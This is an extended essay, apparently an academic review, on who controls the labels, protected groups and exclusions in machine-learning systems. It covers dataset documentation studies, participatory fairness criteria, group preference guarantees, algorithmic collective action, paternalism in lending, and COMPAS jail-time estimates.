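Dataset makers also tried hard to remove human bias from their data, which Scheuerman and colleagues call valuing impartiality over positionality. Positionality is the way a person's social position and experience shape what they notice and how they classify it. The makers of PASCAL VOC, a well-known object recognition dataset, described their pictures as very "unbiased" because they were personal photos that nobody had taken for computer vision research. The makers of a ship dataset, by contrast, saw bias in ordinary people's photos and avoided pictures from the web because people tend to upload the attractive ones.

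Scheuerman and colleagues don't think any source is free of values. They recommend that dataset makers publish positionality statements, which describe how the authors' background might have shaped the work, and report the demographics of authors and annotators. They add that nobody should have to disclose personal information that could endanger them. They also recommend that makers state which uses they refuse to support, and sometimes recruit annotators for their experience. In one study they cite, people familiar with gang activity labelled Twitter posts significantly differently from people who weren't.

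The fourth trade-off, model work over data work, has the most straightforward evidence. The CMU-MultiPIE paper, which presents a face dataset, describes a system of 15 cameras and 18 flashes. Papers often gave far more of this technical detail than information about how the data were collected or labelled. Of the 69 datasets whose papers gave a web address, only 46 were still available at that address. Just one dataset, CAFE, was in an institutional repository. Scheuerman and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, repositories that keep old versions, plans for maintenance, and publication venues that reward people for making and documenting data.

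CAFE and the fisheries dataset show that computer vision researchers could already work in the recommended ways. They also suggest that "trade-off" is a little too strong in places. The plastic surgery team did get its pictures by going around people's wish for privacy. But a team that labels images cheaply hasn't necessarily treated anyone badly, and adding a sentence about pay would have taken almost no effort. Its absence is evidence about the team's reporting, but only weak evidence about how the team treated its workers.

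### What silence in a paper can show

Scheuerman and colleagues reason that if makers leave something out of their documentation, they don't value it much, but there may be other explanations. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators in 2022. One of them, Amir Zamir, said creators hold back because they expect reviewers to copy any flaws they describe into a rejection. Another team, which filmed people assembling IKEA furniture, wanted more women in its dataset but couldn't afford to keep recruiting, and women made up only a quarter of participants. These creators cared about things that their papers or their data might not show.

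A sample of published datasets also leaves out the ones that creators decided not to publish. Julien Cornebise told Orr and Crawford about a dataset of satellite images showing refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur. His team put care first and never released it, because an army or a terrorist group might have used it to find targets.

But the interviews also support the 2021 findings. A creator of YFCC, a huge collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, said that the team had treated privacy only as a legal matter and probably should have done more. And if reviewers punish honesty about limitations, the field's incentives discourage care, whatever individual researchers think. Scheuerman and colleagues allow for this, writing that makers may hide their choices "intentionally or not" and that conferences, journals and teaching also bear responsibility. Their study is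 therefore better evidence about computer vision as a discipline than about the people who made any particular dataset. Orr and Crawford's evidence is also limited, because only 18 of the 47 creators they approached agreed to talk, and those interested in responsible practice may have been more willing to do so.

Watching people build a dataset gives a fuller picture than either papers or interviews. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) followed a group from companies and universities as it built a benchmark from footage recorded by head-mounted cameras that people wore at home and elsewhere. The group described the activities as unscripted and "in the wild", but its members had advised participants on how to keep the action in view and had agreed with them what each activity should and shouldn't include. That description leaves out a great deal of careful work and its effect on the footage.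 Engdahl's findings add to the evidence that makers' descriptions omit important choices.

The datasets date from 1994 to 2020, with a median of 2011. The counts pool all these years, so they can't show whether practice was improving. Datasheets, the best-known template for describing a dataset, first appeared in 2018, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring statements about social impact only in 2020. It would be unfair to judge a paper from 2005 by those standards. The counts still describe the material that researchers inherited, since a dataset can remain in use long after its makers have stopped working on it.

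The coding is another concern, because Scheuerman did most of it and the team calculated no formal score for how often two coders reached the same answer. The authors reply that such a score suits their task poorly, because coding a paper required understanding how people make computer vision datasets, and individual cases could be disputed. Instead, each author recoded five randomly chosen datasets from each colleague's share, and they met to settle disagreements. They also checked for inconsistent entries and published their data and codebook.

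That is a reasonable defence of the counts. Anyone can check whether a paper mentions pay, and a few errors wouldn't change a result like 4 out of 63. Excluding the nine cases in which the authors did their own labelling, at most 4 of the other 54 mentioned pay. The defence is weaker for the four trade-offs, because another team could read the same statements and decide that makers valued "reliability" where Scheuerman and colleagues saw "impartiality". An agreement score would have given some idea of how often that happens.

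The authors expect some computer vision researchers to reject their descriptions. They say that their backgrounds are in human-computer interaction, computer science and sociology, and that they did the work at Google. They think acknowledging this perspective strengthens the study. The disclosure helps readers judge their interpretation, but asking the dataset makers would have tested it. The 2020 programme included plans for interviews and laboratory visits, and Scheuerman examined data workers in a study published in 2025.

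The 2021 study's biggest limitation for the question of who should decide is that it examines research datasets, not actual decisions such as a bank refusing a loan or a welfare office choosing whom to investigate. Scheuerman and colleagues say that their findings extend to other kinds of machine learning, though they recommend a separate study of values in each. The argument about infrastructure partly connects datasets to decisions. For instance, YFCC became the basis for MegaFace, a dataset that companies and law enforcement agencies have used to improve facial recognition.

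These findings apply less directly to lending. A bank usually takes its labels from its own repayment records, so there may be no annotators to describe and no web images to scrape. The more general finding, that people choose what to record and seldom explain the choice, still applies. Fieldwork inside a company, such as Passi and Barocas's study of a corporate data science team, is better evidence of how institutions make such choices.

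### Whether the remedies have worked

Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled datasheets on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and how others may use it. Data statements, a similar template for language data, also record who the speakers and annotators were. A datasheet for the invented clinic would record that the label is high cost, that the managers wanted to predict serious illness, and that an analyst had dropped 50 people without records. An outside doctor who read it could see within minutes that the label did not match what the managers wanted to predict.

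Conferences have pushed researchers towards this kind of reporting. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and encouraged authors to use datasheets or similar templates. It began requiring a valid data licence in 2022 and disclosure of any use of large language models in 2023. By 2025 it had made structured documentation compulsory.

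Compliance looks high. *Croissant Baker* (2026) checked the 497 papers that the track accepted in 2025 for metadata in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format, and found a retrievable file for 426 of them (85.7%). Nearly all the papers without a file had no public link to a dataset. Only 3 of the 72 papers without a link had a file, compared with 423 of the other 425. In the 2021 study's sample, a third of the web addresses in the papers no longer led to the data. The two samples differ in field and age, so some of the contrast would exist anyway, but the recommendations about data work do seem to have caught on at this conference.

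A retrievable file can list every column and licence correctly without explaining why the makers chose those columns. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* similarly criticises the conference's earlier rules for asking mostly for descriptive information. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 popular datasets on four public sites, including Hugging Face and Kaggle. It found that information about how to use a dataset was the most common kind, and concluded that the field needs to put more effort into documentation. Usage information helps people adopt a dataset but doesn't help them much in deciding whether its categories are any good.

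*TEDI* (2025) compares datasets by whether their documentation mentions an independent ethics review, an audit, or a process for removing someone's record. These indicators would make it easier to repeat the 2021 counts on newer datasets. They would also share the counts' main weakness, because dataset makers can mention an ethics review without saying what the reviewers objected to or whether anything changed.

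Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, analysed every positionality statement at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, from 2018 to 2024. The statements became much more common in 2024, when the conference's programme chairs recommended them. Schroeder and colleagues found some thoughtful examples, but other authors listed parts of their identity without discussing how these affected the research. Few reflected on the effects of working for a company. Some cited their identity to excuse choices of method.

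In *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, Singh, Dechant and colleagues found much the same in human-computer interaction, where positionality statements have a longer history. They reviewed 11 years of papers from CHI, the field's main conference, and surveyed 75 researchers. Researchers often saw the statements as a box-ticking exercise, and authors seldom discussed how their position had influenced the work.

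Schroeder and colleagues worry that a bare list of identities may even do harm, because readers will fall back on stereotypes to guess what a person from a given group must think. The statement in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* does better, since it explains how the authors' training might lead them to describe values differently from computer vision researchers. But it mentions their employer, Google, without considering what difference the company might have made, an omission that Schroeder and colleagues found to be common. They conclude that conferences should protect researchers from the risks of disclosure, support those whose fields have no tradition of such reflection, and test whether these measures work.

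A more useful statement would connect a fact about the makers to a choice in the data. For example, the makers could write, "We are cardiologists, so we defined serious illness mainly by heart disease and may have missed psychiatric patients." A patient could dispute that choice, but would learn little from reading only that two of the makers are cardiologists.

Denton and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to contest datasets, but under most of the 2021 recommendations, dataset makers would explain their decisions better and still be the ones making them. The main exceptions are the recommendations on consent and on letting data subjects and annotators opt out. Opting out, though, doesn't let someone change the categories the dataset applies to everyone else.

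## The case for giving control to the people affected

When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant may lose a house or a business, while the bank loses some interest. The bank won't learn of its mistake, because it sees repayment only on the loans it grants (the "selective labels" problem). Decision subjects are harmed most by such errors, so they have the strongest reason to look for them. This is one argument for giving them control over labels, protected categories and exclusions.

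The people affected also know things the institution doesn't. In Boston, the designers of a tool for scheduling school start times wanted to spend less on buses, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of children of different ages. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the designers overlooked the burden on families with children at several schools, especially lower-income parents with inflexible working hours. The tool failed for lack of support, and parents with children at two schools could have warned the designers about the problem.

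People have a claim to a say in rules that bind them, even if they wouldn't write better ones. Towns don't test residents' knowledge of planning before letting them vote. This argument is strongest for public bodies, because a defendant can't choose another court the way a borrower can try another bank. The argument also weakens the case for institutional control wherever the choice is a value judgement that expertise can't settle, such as whether to treat groups as equal.

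Participation means any arrangement that gives decision subjects a say. It can be as weak as a consultation that the institution is free to ignore. A vote or a veto gives people more power, because the institution has to accept the result. People can also act without permission, for instance by changing the data a company uses to train its model.

### Asking people to write the criteria

Researchers who consult the public about fairness have usually asked people to choose between existing metrics, models or predictions. Robertson and Salehi (2020) object in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* that people may not like any of the options. Whoever selects those options has also made much of the decision before the public is consulted.

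In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let people write their own criteria instead. They recruited 18 people with no training in AI and showed them a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The researchers had trained it on a public German dataset of 1,000 people with 20 features each, and it was right 76% of the time.

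Sessions took about 95 minutes. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then explained eight existing metrics as examples, and participants used a prototype to choose features, divide people into groups, build formulas and set the largest gap they would tolerate. When the software couldn't express an idea, the researchers wrote code for it on the spot. Finally, participants saw how the model did on their criteria. They produced 47 in total:

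| Kind of criterion | Criteria | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers get a good rating as often as others |
| Several existing metrics together | 8 | 6 | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new metric for outcomes | 6 | 5 | Among people with bad credit and loans of up to 24 months, foreign workers get a good rating as often as others |
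| A rule about how the model works | 18 | 12 | The model ignores gender, foreign worker status and whether the applicant has a telephone |

Participants looked beyond the usual protected categories. Of the 15 criteria that used one existing metric, only two concerned age or gender, and the other 13 concerned features such as type of job. One participant wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, although analyses of credit data typically treat only the young as a protected group. The largest group of criteria concerned how the model reaches its ratings, a process that an auditor who compares approval rates would not examine.

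Ten of the 18 rules about how the model works required it to leave features out, the kind of rule that harmed Asian patients in Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes example. Luo and colleagues' participants learned whether the model passed their tests, but not who would gain or lose loans if a bank enforced those tests. A bank that wanted to adopt criteria like these should first show people those consequences and let them revise the criteria.

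The menu problem also remains, because participants could rewrite the metric but had to accept the dataset's 20 features and its record of who had "good credit". Similarly, patients at the invented clinic could write any fairness rule they wanted, but it would have to treat high cost as illness.

The participants may not have been typical decision subjects. Luo and colleagues recruited them through a university's public postings and social media. The 18 participants had an average age of 31, and 12 had already had a loan approved. One said a lender had rejected them for being an immigrant, and a sample of people with similar experiences might have written different criteria. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was limited and say researchers should involve marginalised groups in particular.

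No bank had promised to use the 47 criteria. That is normal for a research study, but institutions can also ignore what people say in a real consultation. They can hold workshops, launch the system they had already planned, and then cite the workshops as evidence of public support. Critics call this token participation. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, objected to a welfare-fraud model that the city went on to pilot.

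An institution can partly answer the charge by announcing beforehand which choices are open, publishing what people ask for, and giving reasons whenever it refuses, but it would still make the final decision. Consultation can still be useful, since the Boston designers needed only to hear about the problem. But it depends on the institution wanting to hear about problems, and it does little for people whose interests conflict with the institution's.

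### Disagreement among the people consulted

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child abuse hotline have used a risk score since 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people about a similar tool, using synthetic records. Eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents.

The researchers asked about five sensitive features: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged abuser's gender. For each, participants said whether a fair algorithm should have equal error rates across groups, predict high risk equally often across groups, or ignore the feature. They supported equal error rates in 66.7% of answers, equal prediction rates in 43.3%, and ignoring the feature in 41.7%.

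These percentages are hard to interpret because participants understood the questions differently. Some thought the researchers were asking whether equal rates would be enough to make an algorithm fair. Others thought the question was whether fairness required equal rates, or whether someone should force the algorithm to produce them. One parent thought similar rates would be ideal but answered "no" because an algorithm could be fair without them. A ballot with the same wording would have combined answers to different questions.

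Participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and said which child, if either, should have priority. They all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. In three pairs, no answer had a majority. When the children differed only in age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five treated the two equally.

Some disagreements were about means. One parent wanted the algorithm to ignore race because using race would allow systemic racism, while a social work student wanted it to use race to counteract racial bias. Evidence about what each rule does could help settle a dispute like that, but not one about whether a four-year-old's case should come before a twelve-year-old's.

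The sample also left out important views. Cheng and colleagues recruited the parents through their own social media and parent groups, not among families under investigation. None of the four parents identified as Black, although the over-representation of Black children in American child welfare is a major controversy.

### What a public vote would decide

A larger and more varied group wouldn't necessarily agree more. For *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 US residents. Of these, 598 read about an algorithm that helps companies choose whom to interview, and 595 about one that helps courts make bail decisions.

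The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version of the algorithm. One version treated similar people equally whatever their group, another gave priority to historically marginalised groups, and a third gave priority to historically privileged ones. A control group received no information about how the algorithm treated different groups. Everyone then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

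People across the political spectrum, and of different races and genders, liked equal treatment and disliked priority for the privileged, but they disagreed about priority for the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it about as poorly as priority for the privileged. In bail decisions, opinion divided by race instead, and non-White participants rated it more favourably than White participants did. Gender made no significant difference in either case.

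The agreement was larger than the disagreement. On a scale that roughly measures the share of variation a factor explains, the version people read scored between 0.14 and 0.24, while its interactions with politics in hiring and with race in bail scored only 0.02 or 0.03. So a vote could probably rule out an algorithm that openly favours the privileged, but a vote on whether to correct for past injustice would be contentious.

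The result would also depend on who could vote. Two-thirds of the sample were White, so a majority vote on bail could override the non-White participants, who rated priority for marginalised people as highly as equal treatment. Giving control to the public is therefore different from giving it to the people affected, most obviously when most voters will never face the decision.

Lima and colleagues found that telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups did not significantly change their ratings. The short passage in Nyarko and colleagues' survey did change people's answers, perhaps because it explained how a particular rule would hurt particular defendants. If so, voters need to see what a proposed rule would do, rather than just a general history of discrimination.

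### Preference guarantees

One alternative to a majority vote is to give each group a veto. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) developed a mathematical version of this idea for fields such as medicine, where a model may legally use characteristics like sex and ethnicity. They train separate models for different groups, and require that most members of each group would prefer their group's model to any other group's model and to a pooled model that ignores group membership.

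Let $R_z(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ among people in group $z$. Let $h_z$ be that group's own model and $h_0$ the pooled one. The guarantees are

$$R_z(h_z)\le R_z(h_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_z(h_z)\le R_z(h_{z'})\ \text{for every other group } z'.$$

Ustun and colleagues call the comparison with the pooled model "rationality" and the comparison with other groups' models "envy-freeness". If both conditions hold, a group has no collective reason to hide its membership or pretend to be another group.

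They illustrate the need for this with 604 records from group A and 600 from group B, in which the same features point to opposite outcomes. A pooled model learns A's pattern because A has four more records:

| Approach | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 33% | 67% |
| Pooled model with equal accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Separate models | 33% | 33% |

Forcing the pooled model to be equally accurate for both groups makes A worse off and still leaves B with more errors than necessary.

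Separate models can also do harm, because a small group may have too few records to train a good one. The researchers' procedure therefore starts with a pooled model and splits it by features such as age or sex. It then checks the resulting models on records not used in training, and discards any arrangement in which a group would do significantly better with another model. On five datasets, covering income, two measures of reoffending, sleep apnoea and lung cancer, their main version produced no statistically significant violations of this rule. In the apnoea data, accuracy rose by 30.8 percentage points for the group that gained most.

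That test could miss harm to a small group that has too few records to prove it. The phrase "most of each group" also needs care, because a model can make fewer errors for a group without benefiting most of its members. Suppose the pooled model makes 30 errors in a group of 100 and the group's own model makes 20, correcting 15 mistakes and adding five. Fifteen people gain and five lose, but the other 80 get the same prediction from both models and have no reason to prefer either.

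More importantly, nobody votes, and Ustun and colleagues instead infer people's preferences from the models' accuracy. This is sensible for a patient who wants a correct diagnosis, but many loan applicants would prefer a mistaken approval to an accurate refusal. Ustun and colleagues themselves consider equal treatment across groups more suitable for hiring and sentencing.

Accuracy also depends on the label. The invented clinic's model predicts high cost perfectly, so it satisfies both guarantees while 25 seriously ill people in group B go without care. If the clinic let the groups vote instead, B could demand a model that predicts illness. But that would take 25 places from people in A, and A could use its veto, which protects people from new harms, to keep benefiting from an existing one.

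A group veto would also need rules for who belongs to each group and whether people can identify their own race or gender. A right to refuse automated decisions avoids that problem by giving each person a veto over their own case, but it leaves the automated system in place for everyone else.

### Changing the data without permission

People affected by an algorithm can sometimes change what it does without the institution's agreement. In the #DeclineNow campaign, DoorDash delivery drivers collectively rejected low-paying orders so that the company's algorithm would raise the pay. Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic collective action" when a group coordinates its behaviour or data to change what an algorithm does.

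In *Fairness for the People, by the People*, Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to fairness. In their example, a company trains a model to recognise skills in CVs. Minority applicants may have more practical experience and fewer degrees, so the model overlooks what they can do. If many of them describe running shifts in a shop as management experience, a later version of the model may learn to recognise that experience.

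Their method changes only labels, and has four steps:

1. Members of the minority form a collective. Those with a negative label, written 0, become candidates for a change.
2. The collective estimates how likely each candidate would be to have a positive label, written 1, if they belonged to the majority.
3. It ranks the candidates and changes the labels of those at the top from 0 to 1, up to a chosen number.
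4. The company trains its model on everyone's data as usual.

Nobody can observe what label a person would have had as a member of another group. The researchers therefore propose three ways of ranking candidates:

| Method | A candidate's score |
|---|---|
| Rank by probability | The chance of a positive label, according to a model trained only on majority data |
| Rank by label | The number of positive labels among the $k$ most similar majority members |
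| Rank by distance | Minus the average distance to the $k$ nearest majority members with positive labels |

Suppose $k$ is 3. If two of a candidate's three nearest majority neighbours have positive labels, the candidate scores 2 by label. If the three nearest majority members with positive labels are at distances 1, 2 and 3, the candidate scores −2 by distance. A candidate who scored −1 would rank ahead of them.

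Ben-Dov and colleagues measured unfairness mainly by averaging the gaps between the groups in true positive rates and false positive rates. In a small example, they changed six labels and reduced this figure from 0.13 to 0.03, while the error rate stayed at 0.15. They then tested the method on six datasets, two on income and one each on reoffending, school exam results, online comments and photographs of birds.

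Larger collectives reduced unfairness more, but the gains levelled off once about 30% of the minority took part. None of the three methods was best in every case, though choosing labels at random generally did worst. Past a certain point, changing more labels made unfairness rise again. With data on only ten majority members, ranking by probability still achieved a similar balance of fairness and accuracy, although it could require more label changes.

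The collective can fail by guessing wrongly about which labels to change. Let $S$ be the share of people whose prediction would stay the same if the features linked to group membership changed. If the company's model always picks the most common label for each set of features, then

$$S\ge 1-\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{(1-2\rho)\,\alpha}\,\tau .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the collective's share of the training data, $\rho$ is how often it picks the wrong label, and $\tau$ measures how strongly labels depend on the group-linked features. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\tau=0.05$, a collective that never picks the wrong label gets a guarantee of about 77%. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the guarantee falls to about 61%. The formula is also optimistic because its derivation assumes the collective is a random sample of the whole population.

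A minority acting alone can't generally achieve perfect fairness. Ben-Dov and colleagues analyse a case in which the majority is much larger and the features that predict its labels work badly for the minority. The model learns the majority's pattern almost regardless of what the minority does. Even if every minority member with a negative label changes it, the model's predictions for the minority are no better than chance. Companies' own methods can remove the measured gap entirely, but in the experiments they did so only by making many more errors. When the researchers allowed only a small increase in errors, the minority's collective action did about as well as the companies' methods.

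### When collective action fails

The biggest practical obstacle is that the people affected often don't supply the labels. Ben-Dov and colleagues suggest song skips and comment reports as suitable cases, because users control them. But defendants can't edit their arrest records, which supply the label in the COMPAS data used for one of the experiments. The researchers also suggest that borrowers could report paid rent and utility bills as repaid loans, which would work only if the lender accepted those reports. Their results show how relabelling could change a model, but don't establish that people in all these situations could relabel their data.

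The company also has to train on the new data. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, point out that it can instead use older data or wait for a model that resists the changes. Privacy protection can be another obstacle. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines collective action against companies that use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, report its finding that such training can make collective action less successful.

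Other groups can organise too. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) warns of unexpected interactions when two groups with separate aims act on the same system. Battiloro and colleagues show mathematically that how much success a collective can be guaranteed depends on its size and on how well its goals fit with other collectives' goals. If two groups attach different labels to the same features, each weakens the other. A large group that wanted to keep its advantage could use the same methods, and Ben-Dov and colleagues acknowledge that malicious groups might do so.

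Collective action also has a problem of representation, because a collective can act without permission from the rest of the minority, just as it can act without the company's. If 30% of a group changes its labels, the other 70% live with the resulting model, as does everyone outside the group. Acting without their permission is easier to defend when the institution has ignored complaints than when people could have voted.

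### Acting after the model is in use

Bhange and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the company to retrain its model. They imagine a photo-sharing site whose automatic tags are less accurate for some users' pictures, so those pictures appear in fewer searches. The users submit public images to the site's model and pool its answers. They train their own imitation of the model on those answers and use it to find small changes to an image's pixels that push the real model towards the correct tag. Each user then makes these changes to a picture before uploading it.

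In tests on two collections of everyday images and one of faces, collectives of modest size closed most of the accuracy gap for the worst-served groups. People acting alone needed up to 308 times as many queries in total to reach similar accuracy, and pooling could save effort with as few as five to ten members.

The method depends on access to the model, including the probabilities it gives for each answer. If the imitation is poor, changes that work on the imitation may not work on the real model. If the company replaces its model, the collective may have to start again.

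Users also need to know the correct answer in advance, because each class of image requires its own changes. Someone uploading a picture of their dog knows the answer, but a loan applicant can't know for certain whether they will repay. A benefit claimant who altered an official record to get a better score could be prosecuted for fraud.

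## Whether the institution's control is paternalism, self-interest or domination

Critics who think banks and hospitals have too much control over labels, groups and exclusions disagree about what is wrong with it. Some object that the institution decides what is good for people without asking them, others that it serves its own interests, and others that nobody can stop it, whatever it decides. A bank can answer the first objection by asking borrowers what they want, but asking won't help if the bank already knows and cares more about its profits.

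### Three conditions for paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another if it:

1. interferes with their liberty or autonomy,
2. does so without their consent, and
3. does so only because it believes this will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

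Clear cases of interference include threatening force, lying, imposing new requirements, and withholding information that a person has a right to. Dworkin finds other cases harder. A father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it isn't obvious that the father has interfered with anything. Dworkin also asks whether the "only" in the third condition is too strict, since people often act for several reasons.

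Most choices in building a model don't meet these conditions, but some do. The examples below are newly invented, except for the clinic's label and its missing records.

| Choice | Reason for it | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| **Label:** the clinic uses high cost to stand for serious illness | It has billing records | No |
| **Label:** a hospital predicts survival, and its doctors mention only the treatment with the best score | It thinks patients who heard about a gentler treatment would choose badly | Yes |
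| **Group:** a bank records applicants' sex | It wants to check that it is obeying the law | No |
| **Group:** a bank classes everyone over 75 as vulnerable and blocks their large transfers | It wants to protect them from fraudsters | Yes, unless they agreed to it |
| **Exclusion:** an analyst drops 50 patients who have no records | The analysis is easier without them | No |
| **Exclusion:** a welfare office bars people with a history of mental illness from its automated service | It thinks a refusal by computer would upset them | Yes, unless they agreed to it |

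A label isn't paternalistic in itself, since the second hospital could predict survival and still tell patients about both treatments and let them choose. A choice of label can also do harm without being paternalistic, as with the clinic's cost label.

### Refusing a loan

A bank that refuses a loan to spare the applicant a default acts without the applicant's consent and for their own good. It is less clear whether the bank interferes with their liberty, because applicants have no more right to the bank's money than the child had to the inheritance. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. The refusal is paternalistic on that definition because it overrules the applicant's judgement that the loan is worth the risk. The broader definition seems better for lending. A bank that refuses in order to protect its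 profit isn't paternalistic on either definition, even if the refusal benefits the applicant.

A model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, makes it possible to compare these two banks. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If $p$ is the chance of repayment, the expected change in the score is

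$$75p-150(1-p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above two-thirds. In one version, a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so its expected profit is $p-4(1-p)$. That is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8.

| Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Expected profit | Bank that protects borrowers' scores | Bank that maximises profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −15 | −1.0 | Refuses | Refuses |
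| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | Lends | Refuses |
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | Lends | Lends |

With these numbers, the protective bank lends to more people than the profit-seeking one. If a bank refused the applicant in the middle row and said it was for their own sake, the applicant would have good reason to doubt it. A very cautious bank might still point to the 30% chance of losing 150 points.

### When a fairness rule harms borrowers

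Liu and colleagues applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using records of people's race and of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. They compared a bank that only maximised profit with banks that also had to meet either equal selection rates or equal opportunity. When a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, only the equal selection rates policy lowered the average credit score of Black people.

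The bank equalised its rates by lending to many more Black people, including some whose scores would fall on average. It would have done worse by lending to fewer white people instead, because they made up 82% of the simulated population and it would have lost a lot of profitable business. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered Black people's average score.

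These results depend on the assumed gains and losses in credit score, and on treating the score as a measure of people's welfare. Being refused a loan also does no direct harm in the model. Liu and colleagues add that fairness rules cause harm in fewer situations if the bank has been underestimating how often a group repays.

They suggest that a bank could instead maximise the disadvantaged group's average gain in score, within a limit on lost profit. This could bring paternalism back. If the bank stops lending because it has reached the limit, it is protecting itself. If it could afford another loan but refuses because the applicant's expected score change is negative, it is acting for the applicant's sake. The applicant might gladly risk a lower score to keep a business open, but the rule doesn't take that preference into account.

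More recent work is more favourable to fairness rules. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare lending policies after the loans have changed borrowers' scores. They find that a fairer policy can leave the lender better off too, for instance if borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group become cheaper to serve after getting a loan than they would after a refusal. But if the lender counts its losses as prediction errors, it can also gain because borrowers have become less creditworthy. So a benefit to the lender isn't good evidence of a benefit to borrowers.

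### Choosing data for people's benefit

The choice of training data can also be paternalistic. In *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, Hagendorff (2020) proposes that developers train systems on the behaviour of the people most competent or "morally versed" for a task. Self-driving cars would learn from calm, experienced drivers, and an online shop would base its recommendations on customers who care about health and the environment.

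Hagendorff raises the objection that this is paternalistic, because developers would decide which data are good and impose the results on people who had not democratically consented. He replies that the aim is to benefit as many people as possible. He adds that machine learning nearly always affects people without their explicit consent, and that a small group of developers already makes choices for millions of users. He would rather they chose values carefully than arbitrarily, and he wants them to publish and justify their criteria.

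The first reply doesn't answer the objection, since paternalists mean well by definition. The second is better, but it only shows that someone should choose carefully, not that a developer should. Of Hagendorff's examples, safer cars are less clearly paternalistic, because they protect pedestrians as well as passengers. The shop is a closer fit, although customers could still search for whatever they liked. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argued for "nudges" that steer people without removing options, wanted to steer people towards their own goals, whereas the shop would steer all its customers towards goals that only some of them hold.

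Hagendorff would leave out some people's data, including that of people with little education or extreme political views, and he accepts that this puts them at a "disadvantage". The exclusion is meant to serve the common good rather than the people excluded, so their complaint is not about paternalism.

If the problem is paternalism, the obvious remedy is to inform people and let them decide. A bank could tell an applicant that 40% of similar borrowers default, and then lend if the applicant still wanted the money. But the bank can reply that it has no obligation to share a risk just because the applicant is willing to take it. Individual consent also works badly for labels, because the clinic needs one label for all 1,000 patients. If the patients disagree, they need some form of participation, which leads to disputes about who gets a vote.

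### Who chooses the objective

Other critics think the institution's good intentions are irrelevant, because it is mostly pursuing its own goals. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, ask who gets to pick an algorithm's objective, and point out that using leading fairness metrics means accepting the owner's objective. An employer that hired exactly the productive applicants would pass a common fairness test, just as the clinic did with its cost label. The test doesn't account for why some applicants had less chance to become productive, or what happens to those the employer turns away.

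Kasy and Abebe illustrate this with the COMPAS data. They estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under the actual risk scores, under scores lowered by a point for Black defendants and raised by a point for white defendants, and under scores that predicted reoffending perfectly.

| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending among Black defendants scored above 4 | 67% | 64% | 100% |
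| Reoffending among white defendants scored above 4 | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average jail time, Black defendants | 49.1 days | 53.0 days | 65.9 days |
| Average jail time, white defendants | 36.9 days | 29.5 days | 42.9 days |
| Range covering the middle half of all defendants' jail times | 23.8 days | 25.0 days | 59.9 days |

By the metric in the first two rows, fairness improves from left to right. But the racial gap in jail time is about 12 days with the adjusted scores and about 23 days in the other two cases. Perfect prediction also more than doubles the spread in jail time among all defendants. The estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded features got higher or lower scores for reasons unrelated to how long they would be in jail anyway, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

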